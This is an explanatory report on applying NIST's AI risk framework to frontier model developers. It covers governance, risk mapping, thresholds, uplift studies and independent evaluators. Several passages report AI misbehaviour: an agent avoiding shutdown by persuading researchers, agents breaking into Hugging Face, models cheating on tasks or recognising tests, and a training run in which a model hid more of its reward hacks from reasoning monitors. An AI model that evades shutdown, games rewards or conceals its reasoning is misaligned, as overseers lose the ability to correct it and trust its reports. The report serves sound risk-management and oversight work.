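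In 2022 Schuett saw no sign that the big technology companies or the AI labs had adopted the model, although the big companies had internal audit teams. Policies from 2025 contain parts of it. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, executives accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together make the final decision on whether a model needs stronger safeguards. This gives the officer real power, but also a part in decisions that a second line would normally challenge. The policy also commits the company to an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedures.

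The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to the full model. Under its safety chapter, signatories assign separate responsibility for overseeing systemic risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the owners, and providing assurance. An internal audit team that covers catastrophic risk and reports to the board is the hardest part to find in developers' public documents. Schuett says a lab without one should give at least one person the job.

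### Govern 3: the workforce and human oversight

Govern 3.1 calls for a varied team to make risk decisions. Frontier developers need one because people can use a general-purpose model in many ways that machine-learning researchers alone are unlikely to identify. Barrett and colleagues would include staff from security, product design, sales, law and ethics, along with outsiders. They add social scientists and historians for risks that arise when a model interacts with institutions. The team is a token effort if it first meets after the company has settled the design and release date, because its members can then only comment.

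Govern 3.2 covers the roles of people who supervise AI systems. The developer has to decide which actions need human approval, who gives it and what that person can do if something looks wrong. Colorado's new law has a useful standard for human review, though it applies to decisions about consumers. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, and must not simply defer to the system's output.

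Agents make that standard harder to meet because they can generate their own sub-goals, as PPC Land notes in its account of the Berkeley profile for agents. An employee who approves hundreds of an agent's actions an hour is not really supervising it. The approval log should record how long people take to decide and how often they refuse. If nobody has ever refused, the company could insert a few actions that staff ought to reject and check whether they do.

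### Govern 4: safety culture and communication

Govern 4.1 calls for a "safety-first mindset", which policy alone cannot create. A developer can at least involve legal and risk staff from the start of a project, reward people who find problems and let employees report concerns safely. Ee and colleagues found a gap in this area in the voluntary commitments that leading AI labs made in July 2023.

California has made part of this compulsory. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Employees can sue over retaliation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). But "covered employees" are only those whose jobs involve assessing,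 managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility. An engineer on an ordinary product team who discovers a serious problem might get no protection. A developer that wants to hear about such problems should open its channel to all staff and contractors and promise them the same protection.

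An empty reporting channel could mean that nothing is wrong or that nobody trusts it. The company can find out more by asking staff anonymously whether they would use it, and by checking what happened to people who used it in the past.

Govern 4.2 is the other Govern outcome that Barrett and colleagues give high priority. Developers should document the risks and likely impacts of their models and tell the people affected. This includes the conditions that could lead to harm, such as a fault that would make many hospitals' or banks' systems fail at once, or a goal the developer specified badly.

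Users need to know which tasks a model does unreliably and which uses the developer prohibits. Companies building on the model need test results, known weaknesses and notice of changes. Regulators need to know about incidents and about risks from models that the public never sees. Developers can publish much of this in a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks. Barrett and colleagues accept that the public version can omit details that would help attackers, such as an unfixed vulnerability, especially if auditors or a trusted information-sharing body can see those details. SB 53 also permits redactions to protect trade secrets and security, but the developer generally has to describe and justify them, and must keep the unredacted version for five years.

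An auditor could test a developer's reporting by taking ten serious faults from its internal records and checking who was told about each one, and when. If customers discovered a weakness that the developer had known about for months, the developer failed to meet Govern 4.2, however much it published. A long system card is therefore poor evidence of good reporting. Risk text that stays the same from one model to the next is also a bad sign.

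Govern 4.3 extends this to testing and incidents. Barrett and colleagues encourage developers to share near misses as well as accidents, through public incident databases or groups such as the Frontier Model Forum. A legal minimum is least adequate for near misses, because most of them injure nobody.

### Govern 5: listening to outsiders

Under Govern 5, a developer must collect and use feedback from people outside the team that built the model. Barrett and colleagues mention users, independent auditors, data labelers and artists whose work went into the training data. Rewards for reporting faults can bring in information that a consultation would miss, and people the system has harmed need a way to appeal.

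Govern 5.2 covers incorporating outside feedback into the design, which is harder than collecting it. Someone has to judge each report and record what was done about it. A developer should be able to show a few cases where an outsider's objection changed a model, and explain why it rejected others. If it can only show a list of meetings, the engagement was probably public relations. Independent evaluators need enough access to make findings the developer may not welcome, and the freedom to report them.

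### Govern 6: suppliers and other third parties

Frontier developers buy data, rent computers and use other people's software, so some of their risks come from suppliers. Govern 6.1 calls for policies on these risks. A developer might require a data supplier to document where its material came from, and reserve a contractual right to inspect the supplier's processes. Suppliers also need a way to report vulnerabilities to the developer.

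Govern 6.2 covers failures by high-risk suppliers. If the company that filters a developer's training data discovers that someone has tampered with the data, the developer has to know which models used it and who can suspend them. Barrett and colleagues point to backups for vital third-party systems and incident plans that cover suppliers. An inspection right that the developer has never used, or a backup it has never switched to, may not work when it is needed. A short exercise with the supplier's staff would show whether the phone numbers in the plan still work.

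## Map: identifying uses, harms and limits of acceptable risk

A person with the authority to stop a model also needs to know what could go wrong with it and how much risk the company has agreed to accept. The Map function covers both. NIST expects an organisation that has completed Map to know enough to make a first decision on whether to design, develop or deploy a system.

A frontier developer should make that decision before the training run, so some of the work concerns a model that doesn't exist yet. This is awkward, but in a survey cited in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), 94% of 51 experts from AI companies, academia and civil society thought that companies trying to match human intelligence should assess risks before training.

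### The five categories and the general-purpose model

Map suits an organization that knows how its AI system will be used. A hospital that buys software for reading X-rays, for example, can write down what the software is for, who will use it, where, and which errors would hurt patients. This is harder for the developer of a frontier model, whose users may be asking at the same time for an opinion on an X-ray, a wedding speech and code for a power station.

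| Category | What the organisation should establish | The difficulty for a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1: context | Purposes, users, settings, relevant laws, risk tolerance | The model has no single purpose or setting |
| Map 2: classification | The system's tasks and methods, and the limits of its knowledge | One label covers thousands of tasks |
| Map 3: capabilities and costs | Benefits, costs of errors, scope of use, human oversight | The same ability can be both a benefit and a danger |
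| Map 4: components | Risks from outside software and data, and the controls on them | The developer is also a supplier to other companies |
| Map 5: impacts | Likelihood and size of each benefit and harm | The worst harms have never happened, so they have no track record |

Map 2, which covers categorizing the AI system, is hard to apply to frontier models. NIST's examples of tasks include classifiers, recommenders and generative models. Calling a frontier model a "generative model" is accurate but gives almost no information about its risks. Barrett and colleagues recommend classifying each broad type of use instead, perhaps with a scheme from the OECD. However, the OECD's document has only one example of a general-purpose model, GPT-3, and classifies it for a single use.

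Map 2 also covers what a system doesn't know. Developers can give examples of uses that exceed a model's knowledge, though they can't list every question it will get wrong. NIST's Playbook also advises developers to check for abilities they didn't plan, and to revisit earlier risk work when they find one. A frontier developer should therefore expect to redo parts of Map during training and again after release.

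Under Map 3, a company weighs benefits against costs. The two are hard to separate for many frontier capabilities. For example, a model that speeds up drug discovery may also make biological weapons easier to develop. The company can limit the intended scope of use, but documenting a limit such as "medical research only" doesn't prevent other uses.

Map 4 covers data and software bought from suppliers. One useful rule in the Playbook is to treat a supplier's obstruction of risk mapping as a sign of higher risk. The same rule should apply to the frontier developer when its customers ask what went into the training data.

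### Listing uses and rating harms

Barrett and colleagues deal with the missing purpose in Map 1.1 by replacing intended use with "reasonably foreseeable" uses, misuses and abuses. They name broad categories of misuse, such as producing disinformation and helping people make weapons. The developer then considers the effects on individuals, groups and society. For effects on rights, the profile goes through articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Article 12, on privacy, raises the question of whether someone could use the model for surveillance.

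"Reasonably foreseeable" is a workable standard because it doesn't require a complete list. Still, a developer can hardly call a misuse unforeseeable if people are already doing it with a competitor's model.

For Map 5.1, the profile lists factors that could make harm severe or catastrophic. Some come from wide use, such as the same bias affecting much of a population, the same fault appearing across critical infrastructure, or rapid job losses. Others are capabilities of the model itself, such as manipulating people, improving its own algorithms, or recognising when it is being tested. Harm will usually be greater when more of these factors are present, particularly if they can compound. For example, an agent that deceives people, recognises tests and can access the internet is more worrying than three agents that each have one of those traits.

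Barrett and colleagues want developers to consider the size of a harm as well as its likelihood, especially when the harm would be irreversible. They suggest that, after a first rating, developers try to estimate harms in deaths or years of healthy life lost. The estimates will be rough, but they can show that one scenario is a thousand times worse than another, even when a risk chart marks both red.

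Published frontier safety frameworks cover much less than this. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) says the frameworks are most useful for risks with four features: the model adds to what existing tools allow, the harm would be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to that harm, and the harm could be sudden or irreversible. All Forum members included at least two of three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and dangerous autonomous behaviour.

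That narrow scope is reasonable in a policy on catastrophes, but it mostly excludes discrimination and job losses, which are on the Berkeley list. A developer that offers its frontier safety framework as proof that it has completed Map has probably left out these harms.

### Four ways to find risks

Even clever people asked to list dangers will mostly name the ones they already worry about. Koessler and Schuett looked at how finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories avoid this, and selected ten techniques for AI companies. Ee and colleagues recommend three of these for Map 1.1: risk taxonomies, scenario analysis and the fishbone method. Threat modelling, which comes from security, is a fourth technique.

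**Risk taxonomies.** The company collects every risk it knows about, sorts them into categories and looks for gaps. Researchers at Google DeepMind did this for accidents in which an AI system pursues the wrong goal. They listed three causes: developers rewarding the wrong behaviour, the system learning the wrong goal despite correct rewards, or both. They combined these with two paths to catastrophe, a single system seeking power and several systems interacting. They found no published scenario for two of the six combinations. Someone then has to work out whether each gap is a danger that everyone has missed or a combination that can't happen.

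Koessler and Schuett recommend a review every three to six months and the use of at least two different taxonomies, since any one will have blind spots. The work can be slow; DeepMind's taxonomy of risks from language models had 23 authors.

In **scenario analysis**, participants reason forward from trends. They pick a few driving forces, combine them into possible futures, discuss the risks in each and plan responses. Suppose a developer picks two forces: whether competitors publish the weights of similar models, and whether customers use its model for advice or as an agent with access to their systems. That gives four scenarios. In the one where competitors publish and customers use agents, refusals by the developer's model will protect the public less, because attackers can use the competitors' models instead. A hijacked agent could also do more damage, because it has access to customers'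 systems.

There is little evidence that scenarios developed this way come true, so the company shouldn't treat them as forecasts. They are more useful for preparing and for recognising early signs that events are moving towards a bad scenario.

In the **fishbone method**, the team starts with a bad event and works backwards. It writes the event at the head of a diagram shaped like a fish skeleton, draws a bone for each category of cause, and keeps asking how each cause might come about until the answers stop being useful. Koessler and Schuett give the example of an AI agent that avoids being shut down during a test. Under "researchers", the team might ask whether the model could persuade one of them to leave it running. Under "procedure", it might find that nobody watches the model during shift changes, which is easy to fix.

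The method is quick, but it assumes that causes form a simple chain. It would therefore be a poor way to study competition between developers, where, when one company hurries, the others have a reason to hurry too.

**Threat modelling.** This means working out how particular attackers could use a model to cause serious harm. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the components, which a team could take in this order:

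1. Choose a severe outcome, using past attacks and expert advice.
2. State the assumptions about the attacker's skills, tools, money and targets.
3. Divide the attack into the stages it must pass through, for example with ATT&CK.
4. Find the stages where attackers usually get stuck, and ask whether the model would help.
5. Link those stages to tests of the model and to safeguards.
6. Update the result as attackers change their methods.

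A criminal gang that wants to shut down a city's water supply may already be able to write convincing phishing emails but know nothing about the equipment that controls the pumps. In that case, the developer learns more from testing the model's knowledge of the equipment than from testing its ability to write phishing emails. The Forum also advises starting with a model's abilities and working out how they could be misused, because a team that starts only with familiar disasters may miss a new one.

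All four techniques depend heavily on who takes part. Ee and colleagues suggest having several teams do the work independently. Comparing the teams' lists also gives a rough estimate of how many risks they have missed, using a method ecologists use to count animals. If two teams find 20 risks each and five risks are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 20 ÷ 5, or 80, of which the teams have found 35. The true total is probably higher, since both teams will tend to notice the obvious risks.

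### Stating the limit as risk or as capability

Once a company knows the risks, it has to decide which are too great. For Map 1.5, Barrett and colleagues want policies that prevent any substantial probability of a severe or catastrophic outcome without adequate mitigation. The limit can be a number, a description or both, and it should reflect what both society and the company find unacceptable. Because frontier models may have unexpected abilities, they also suggest a margin of safety between the worst plausible failure and the limit.

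A company could state its limit as a level of risk, for example "no more than one extra catastrophe in 10,000 years". Or it could name a capability, such as helping a novice make a known chemical weapon, and commit to stronger safeguards once a model has it. Most frontier safety frameworks set limits by capability.

The main argument for capability thresholds is that a developer can test for a capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) accepts that capabilities are easier to evaluate than risk. The Frontier Model Forum agrees, and considers capability a better guide to risk than the amount of computing used in training. The Forum represents companies that are subject to these limits, but it is right that estimates of future catastrophes are very uncertain. A company that wants to release a model could also adjust its assumptions until the estimated risk fell just below the limit.

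The argument for risk thresholds is that they apply to risk itself, which is what people want to limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that capability thresholds often neglect outside factors such as the threat landscape. If twice as many groups start trying to make a weapon, a model becomes more dangerous without becoming more capable. Expressing risks in the same units also lets people compare and add them, which makes it easier to decide where to spend money on safety.

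Capability thresholds are also less precise than they look. In January 2026, Amazon's threshold for cyberattacks was "material uplift" for a moderately skilled attacker, while Anthropic's was the ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks. OpenAI's "High" level covered models that automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or that automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A model could cross some of these thresholds but not others. The Forum admits that developers still have to judge what "significant" means.

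Capability thresholds don't remove the need for a risk tolerance either. After a model crosses one, the developer has to decide whether the safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. Both phrases leave open how much risk may remain, so without a stated tolerance, the people deciding on release have to settle that under pressure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 0% on whether it expressed its risk tolerance at least partly in numbers, because the framework referred only to capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks".

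Risk thresholds and capability thresholds work best together. A company can first choose its risk tolerance, use it to decide which capabilities would be too dangerous without safeguards, and then test for those capabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* supports this use of risk thresholds.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer is considering how its new model might help people carry out one kind of catastrophic attack. It would first have to define "catastrophic". The UK's National Risk Register, for instance, sets the threshold at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage, much higher than the 50 deaths in California's SB 53.

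| Quantity | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Tolerance for added risk | 0.0001 catastrophic events a year |
| Attempts a year | 5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds without the model | 0.1% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds with the model | 0.2% |

The model raises the expected number of catastrophes from 0.005 a year (5 × 0.001) to 0.01 a year (5 × 0.002). The increase of 0.005 a year amounts to one extra catastrophe every 200 years on average, which is 50 times the tolerance of one in 10,000 years. Safeguards must therefore remove 98% of the added risk.

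Removing 98% of the risk is harder than blocking 98% of dangerous requests. If each request had an independent 2% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

The developer can also work backwards to a capability threshold. With five attempts a year, the tolerance allows each attempt's chance of success to rise by 0.002 percentage points, from 0.1% to 0.102%. No practical experiment could detect so small a change, so the developer has to look for a cruder sign of danger, such as whether the model gets novices past a step that normally defeats them. Choosing that sign takes judgement, but the calculation shows that a model could exceed the limit without helping very much.

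The result also depends on what the developer compares its model with. Suppose a competitor has already released an equally helpful model with no safeguards, so that attempts now succeed 0.2% of the time. The new model adds no risk compared with the tools available today, so it needs no safeguards on that basis, but compared with the world before either model, it still needs safeguards that remove 98% of the added risk.

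Companies disagree about which baseline to use. In 2025, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model's risk, while Microsoft, Meta and Amazon used a moving one, comparing models with what was already available. A moving baseline accounts for the fact that one company's safeguards achieve less when attackers can use another model. It also allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which many small increases add up. If 20 models each added exactly the tolerated amount, the total would be one extra catastrophe every 500 years.

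### What to do about the unknown inputs

The tolerance is a choice, but the other three inputs have to be estimated, and nobody can estimate them well. Attackers hide their attempts, and failed plots may leave no trace. Catastrophic successes are too rare to give a reliable rate. Trials that compare people with and without a model can show whether it helps with particular tasks, but not how often a whole plot would succeed. The model might also encourage more people to try. If attempts rose from five to eight a year, the added risk would be 0.011, or 110 times the tolerance.

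A developer can still use ranges to decide whether to release a model. Say its experts think there could be between one and 20 attempts a year, and that the model raises the chance of success by between 0.02 and 1 percentage point. The added risk is then between 0.0002 and 0.2 a year. Even the lowest figure is twice the tolerance, so the developer shouldn't release the model without safeguards. It doesn't know whether those safeguards need to remove half of the added risk or 99.95% of it, so it should plan for the worse case or restrict access while it learns more.

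The ranges also show where more research would help. In this example, the estimate of the model's effect varies by a factor of 50 and the number of attempts by a factor of 20, so better evidence on the model's effect could narrow the answer more.

Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend the Delphi technique for getting the ranges. Experts answer the same questions separately and give their reasons. An organiser shares the answers anonymously, and the experts revise their own, usually over two to four rounds. For near-term forecasts, this tends to work better than either a simple average or an ordinary group discussion. Koessler and Schuett found only one study of its long-term accuracy, a 30-year exercise about mental health care in the United States, in which participants were right about 14 of 18 scenarios. Predicting an attack that has never happened is harder, and experts can agree on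 an estimate that is wrong.

The company should record the ranges, the reasons for them and the events that would make it revise them, such as a real attack or a competitor publishing its own model's weights. An outside reviewer can then change one input and ask whether the company would decide differently. If the company would release the model whatever the reviewer changed, its risk tolerance isn't affecting the decision.

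## Measure: testing models and testing the tests

Much of what a developer records under Map is guesswork, including its estimate of how much a model would help an attacker. Under Measure, the developer replaces as many of those guesses as it can with evidence. NIST wants organisations to test systems before deployment and regularly afterwards, and to report how uncertain the results are. It also wants them to check that the tests themselves are sound, because bad measurements can look convincing.

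| Category | What the organisation does | Example for a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 1: methods | Chooses metrics and involves people who did not build the system | Deciding how to test for help with biological weapons, and who should do it |
| Measure 2: evaluation | Tests the system for safety, security, fairness and other characteristics | Attacking the model's safeguards |
| Measure 3: tracking | Follows known and new risks over time | Repeating the same test of cheating on each new model |
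| Measure 4: feedback | Asks experts and users, and checks field data, to see whether the measurements hold up | Comparing test results with customers' incident reports |

### Choosing what to measure

Under Measure 1.1, a developer starts with its most significant risks, but it may be tempted to start with those that are easiest to measure. A virology quiz costs little and gives a score that anyone can compare across models, whereas a laboratory study with volunteers can take months. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* counted the evaluations in developers' model cards and found that benchmarks, sets of questions that a computer grades, made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

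Benchmarks cost less, and Epoch AI considers them the only evaluations in those model cards whose results an outsider could clearly interpret. But a model may answer questions about viruses well and still be a poor guide for a beginner in a laboratory. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. NIST gives the example of claims about a model's mathematical reasoning that rest on its accuracy at answering maths problems.

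Even a valid benchmark includes only some of the questions that could test the same ability. NIST therefore distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general, as ExecutiveGov explains. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. If the questions are a random sample, its accuracy on all similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. A developer that requires extra safeguards at 85% should not assume this model is below that threshold.

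Measure 2.1 calls for records of the test sets, metrics and tools, so that others can repeat the tests. In early 2026 NIST released draft guidance on running benchmarks for language models and agents. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

### Risks that nobody can measure yet

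Measure 1.1 also requires a developer to document the risks that it "will not – or cannot –" measure. Under Measure 3.2, the developer considers how to track risks for which good techniques or metrics don't exist. Without these two outcomes, a safety report could list only successful tests, and readers might mistake an untested risk for a small one.

Teams of AI agents are a current example. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who investigated, later admitted he lacked good ways to understand what AI is doing and trying to achieve when many agents work together, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

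A developer in this position can still record the risk, assign it an owner and set a date to try measuring it again. It can also count indirect signs, such as incidents involving several agents, or cases where reviewers could not work out why a group of agents acted as it did. These counts don't yield a probability, but if they rise, the company has a reason to restrict the use of agent teams before a proper test exists.

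The entry should say whether the company is unable to measure the risk or has chosen not to. If no method exists, the company needs research to develop one. If the company decides against using a method because it is too slow or expensive, somebody senior should have to sign that decision.

### Dangerous-capability evaluations and red teaming

Eight of the outcomes in Measure 2 cover characteristics of the system, including safety, reliability, transparency and explainability. The other five cover the testing itself, including whether test conditions resemble real use (Measure 2.3) and whether monitoring continues after release, although that monitoring falls mostly under Manage.

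The safety evaluation under Measure 2.6 is the most demanding for a frontier developer. The developer has to keep the remaining risk within its tolerance and show that the system can fail safely, especially when somebody uses it beyond the limits of its knowledge. Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of test.

A **dangerous-capability evaluation** estimates what a model could do for someone who had full use of it. Testers usually switch off the safeguards and then work hard to get the model's best performance, using better prompts, extra tools and repeated attempts. This effort is called elicitation. The results indicate how bad it would be if the safeguards failed. In **red teaming**, people look for ways the safeguards do fail by playing the attacker and trying to make the model do things the developer has forbidden.

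In November 2024, the US and UK governments tested the capabilities and safeguards of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in their first joint test of a model. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model did worse than human experts on questions about biological research, but beat them in some cases once it had bioinformatics tools. It completed 90% of the non-expert cyber tasks and 36% of the apprentice-level ones. Testers also got answers that the safeguards should have blocked. The model is long out of date, but the biology result is still a good argument for elicitation, since testers who left out the tools would have underestimated the model.

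Red teaming is much better at finding weaknesses than at showing there are none. If 300 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. A real attacker might make thousands of attempts or use a method the team never considered.

Capability evaluations reassure developers less than they used to. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. According to passages that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching its thresholds for help with cyberattacks and for dangerous biological information. When a developer can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, its case for release depends on the safeguards, so the red team's results matter more. Google's report therefore includes separate tests of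 what the safeguards cover and how well they resist attack.

### An uplift study from start to finish

A model's test scores don't show how much it helps people. An uplift study measures that by comparing people who have the model with similar people who don't. On 24 November 2026, CAISSI, NIST's centre for advanced AI, released draft guidance on such studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801). The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027, so developers don't yet have a final version to follow.

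The classic design is a randomised trial, like a trial of a new medicine. In an invented example, a developer has worked out that beginners who try to make a certain weapon usually fail at one laboratory step. Its researchers choose a harmless task that needs the same skills. They recruit 120 people who have studied some biology but have little laboratory experience, because they are worried about attackers with that background. Under Measure 2.2, the study has to protect its participants, and they have to represent the relevant population.

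The researchers assign 60 people at random to each of two groups. Everyone gets the same equipment, deadline and internet access. One group also gets the model, with its refusals switched off, and some training in how to use it. The judges don't know which group produced which result. Before the trial starts, the researchers write down which outcome counts and how they will analyse it, since otherwise they could try twenty outcomes and report the one they liked.

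**The comparison group.** As with the baselines under Map, researchers can compare the model either with no AI or with the AI already on the market. A study can include both groups, but it then needs more participants. It is also hard to keep AI away from the no-AI group, because search engines now put AI answers at the top of their results. If participants read those answers, the study will understate how much AI helps.

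Suppose 6 of the 60 people without the model complete the task, and 12 of the 60 with it. The success rate doubles from 10% to 20%, but the groups are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about −3 to +23 percentage points. By the usual standard, the difference is not statistically significant.

The data are compatible with a model that more than triples a beginner's chances, yet a company could truthfully report "no significant uplift", which most readers would take to mean the model doesn't help. The researchers would have needed about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real increase from 10% to 20%.

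**Sources of error.** Some errors make the model look safer than it is. Volunteers may give up on a dull task that a determined attacker would pursue for months, or they may use the model badly. The model may also perform below its real ability because it recognises that it is being tested. Other errors make the model look more dangerous than it is. The harmless task may be easier to explain in writing than the real one, and an attacker who gets past this step may still fail to obtain the materials. Dropouts can bias the result in either direction, especially if participants without the model leave because they are stuck.

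The result also goes out of date. The developer may have a stronger model by the time the researchers finish, and a reassuring study of the old model doesn't show that the new one is safe.

The company should decide how it will respond to each possible result before it sees any. In this example, the rule might be to require strong safeguards unless the study rules out an increase of 15 percentage points or more. The interval extends to 23 points, so the company would have to add the safeguards. A rule that required action only after a statistically significant result would reward the company for running small studies, which rarely produce one.

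The estimate can also go into the risk calculation from Map. If the model leaves the other steps as hard as before, doubling the success rate at this step doubles the chance that the whole plot succeeds.

### Who does the testing

Measure 1.3 calls for regular assessments by internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or" by independent assessors. A company can therefore meet it with internal experts alone. They know the systems well, but the company pays them and can stop them from publishing.

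In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's models, according to OpenAI. Competitors have little reason to be lenient, but the two companies tested only models that were already public. In late 2026, both began to bring outside evaluators into their companies.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company wants to be publicly accountable, but that some of the relevant evidence would help malicious actors or competitors. Independent evaluators can examine that evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic wants them to have no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

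Anthropic and OpenAI were slower to give up control over what evaluators publish. Both had endorsed editorial independence in September, but The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people who told Reuters that the companies were still seeking strict control over the reports as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

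| Evaluator | What it examines | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
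| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Under OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of alignment tests | No public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

METR is a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions only in categories it defined beforehand,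 and that METR can publicly call a redaction unjustified as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval before it publishes.

OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay a report. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's September principles already included time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding that the company ignored its own policy.

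Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. However, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, but OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find the logs, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits the conclusions.

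Critics object most to the limits on access. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complains that the assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the assessors' teams.

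The narrow scopes may be a bigger problem. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR's work at Anthropic does cover the company's practices, so Anthropic's terms are clearly stronger on both scope and publication.

Neither company has solved the problem of who chooses and pays the evaluator. Anthropic is also bringing in the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for evaluators' access or reporting, and no settled funding system. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but thinks pooled or government money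 would be better.

Evaluators also need time. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than human researchers'. They disclosed this, which helps readers decide how far to trust the report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR similarly tried to mark each conclusion that drew on evidence the public can't see.

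### Tracking a risk and checking the metric

Measure 3 is about tracking risks over time, which is easiest when somebody repeats the same test on each new model. The security startup Gray Swan does this publicly for reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating 0.8% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent that had 50 chances to cheat each day would do so about once every two and a half days.

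A falling score on a public test may mean that the models have become more honest, or that developers have trained them on similar scenarios without changing how they behave elsewhere. User reports, which are fed back into the metrics under Measure 3.3, can help distinguish the two because they include situations that no tester thought of.

Several outcomes deal with this weakness. A developer regularly reassesses whether its metrics are appropriate (Measure 1.2), evaluates whether its testing works (Measure 2.13), and compares the results with expert opinion and what happens in real use (Measure 4).

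A Google training run from 2026 shows why these checks matter. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to that written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's safety report:

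| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the model's solutions that suggest reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of reward hacks, there were about 126 by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

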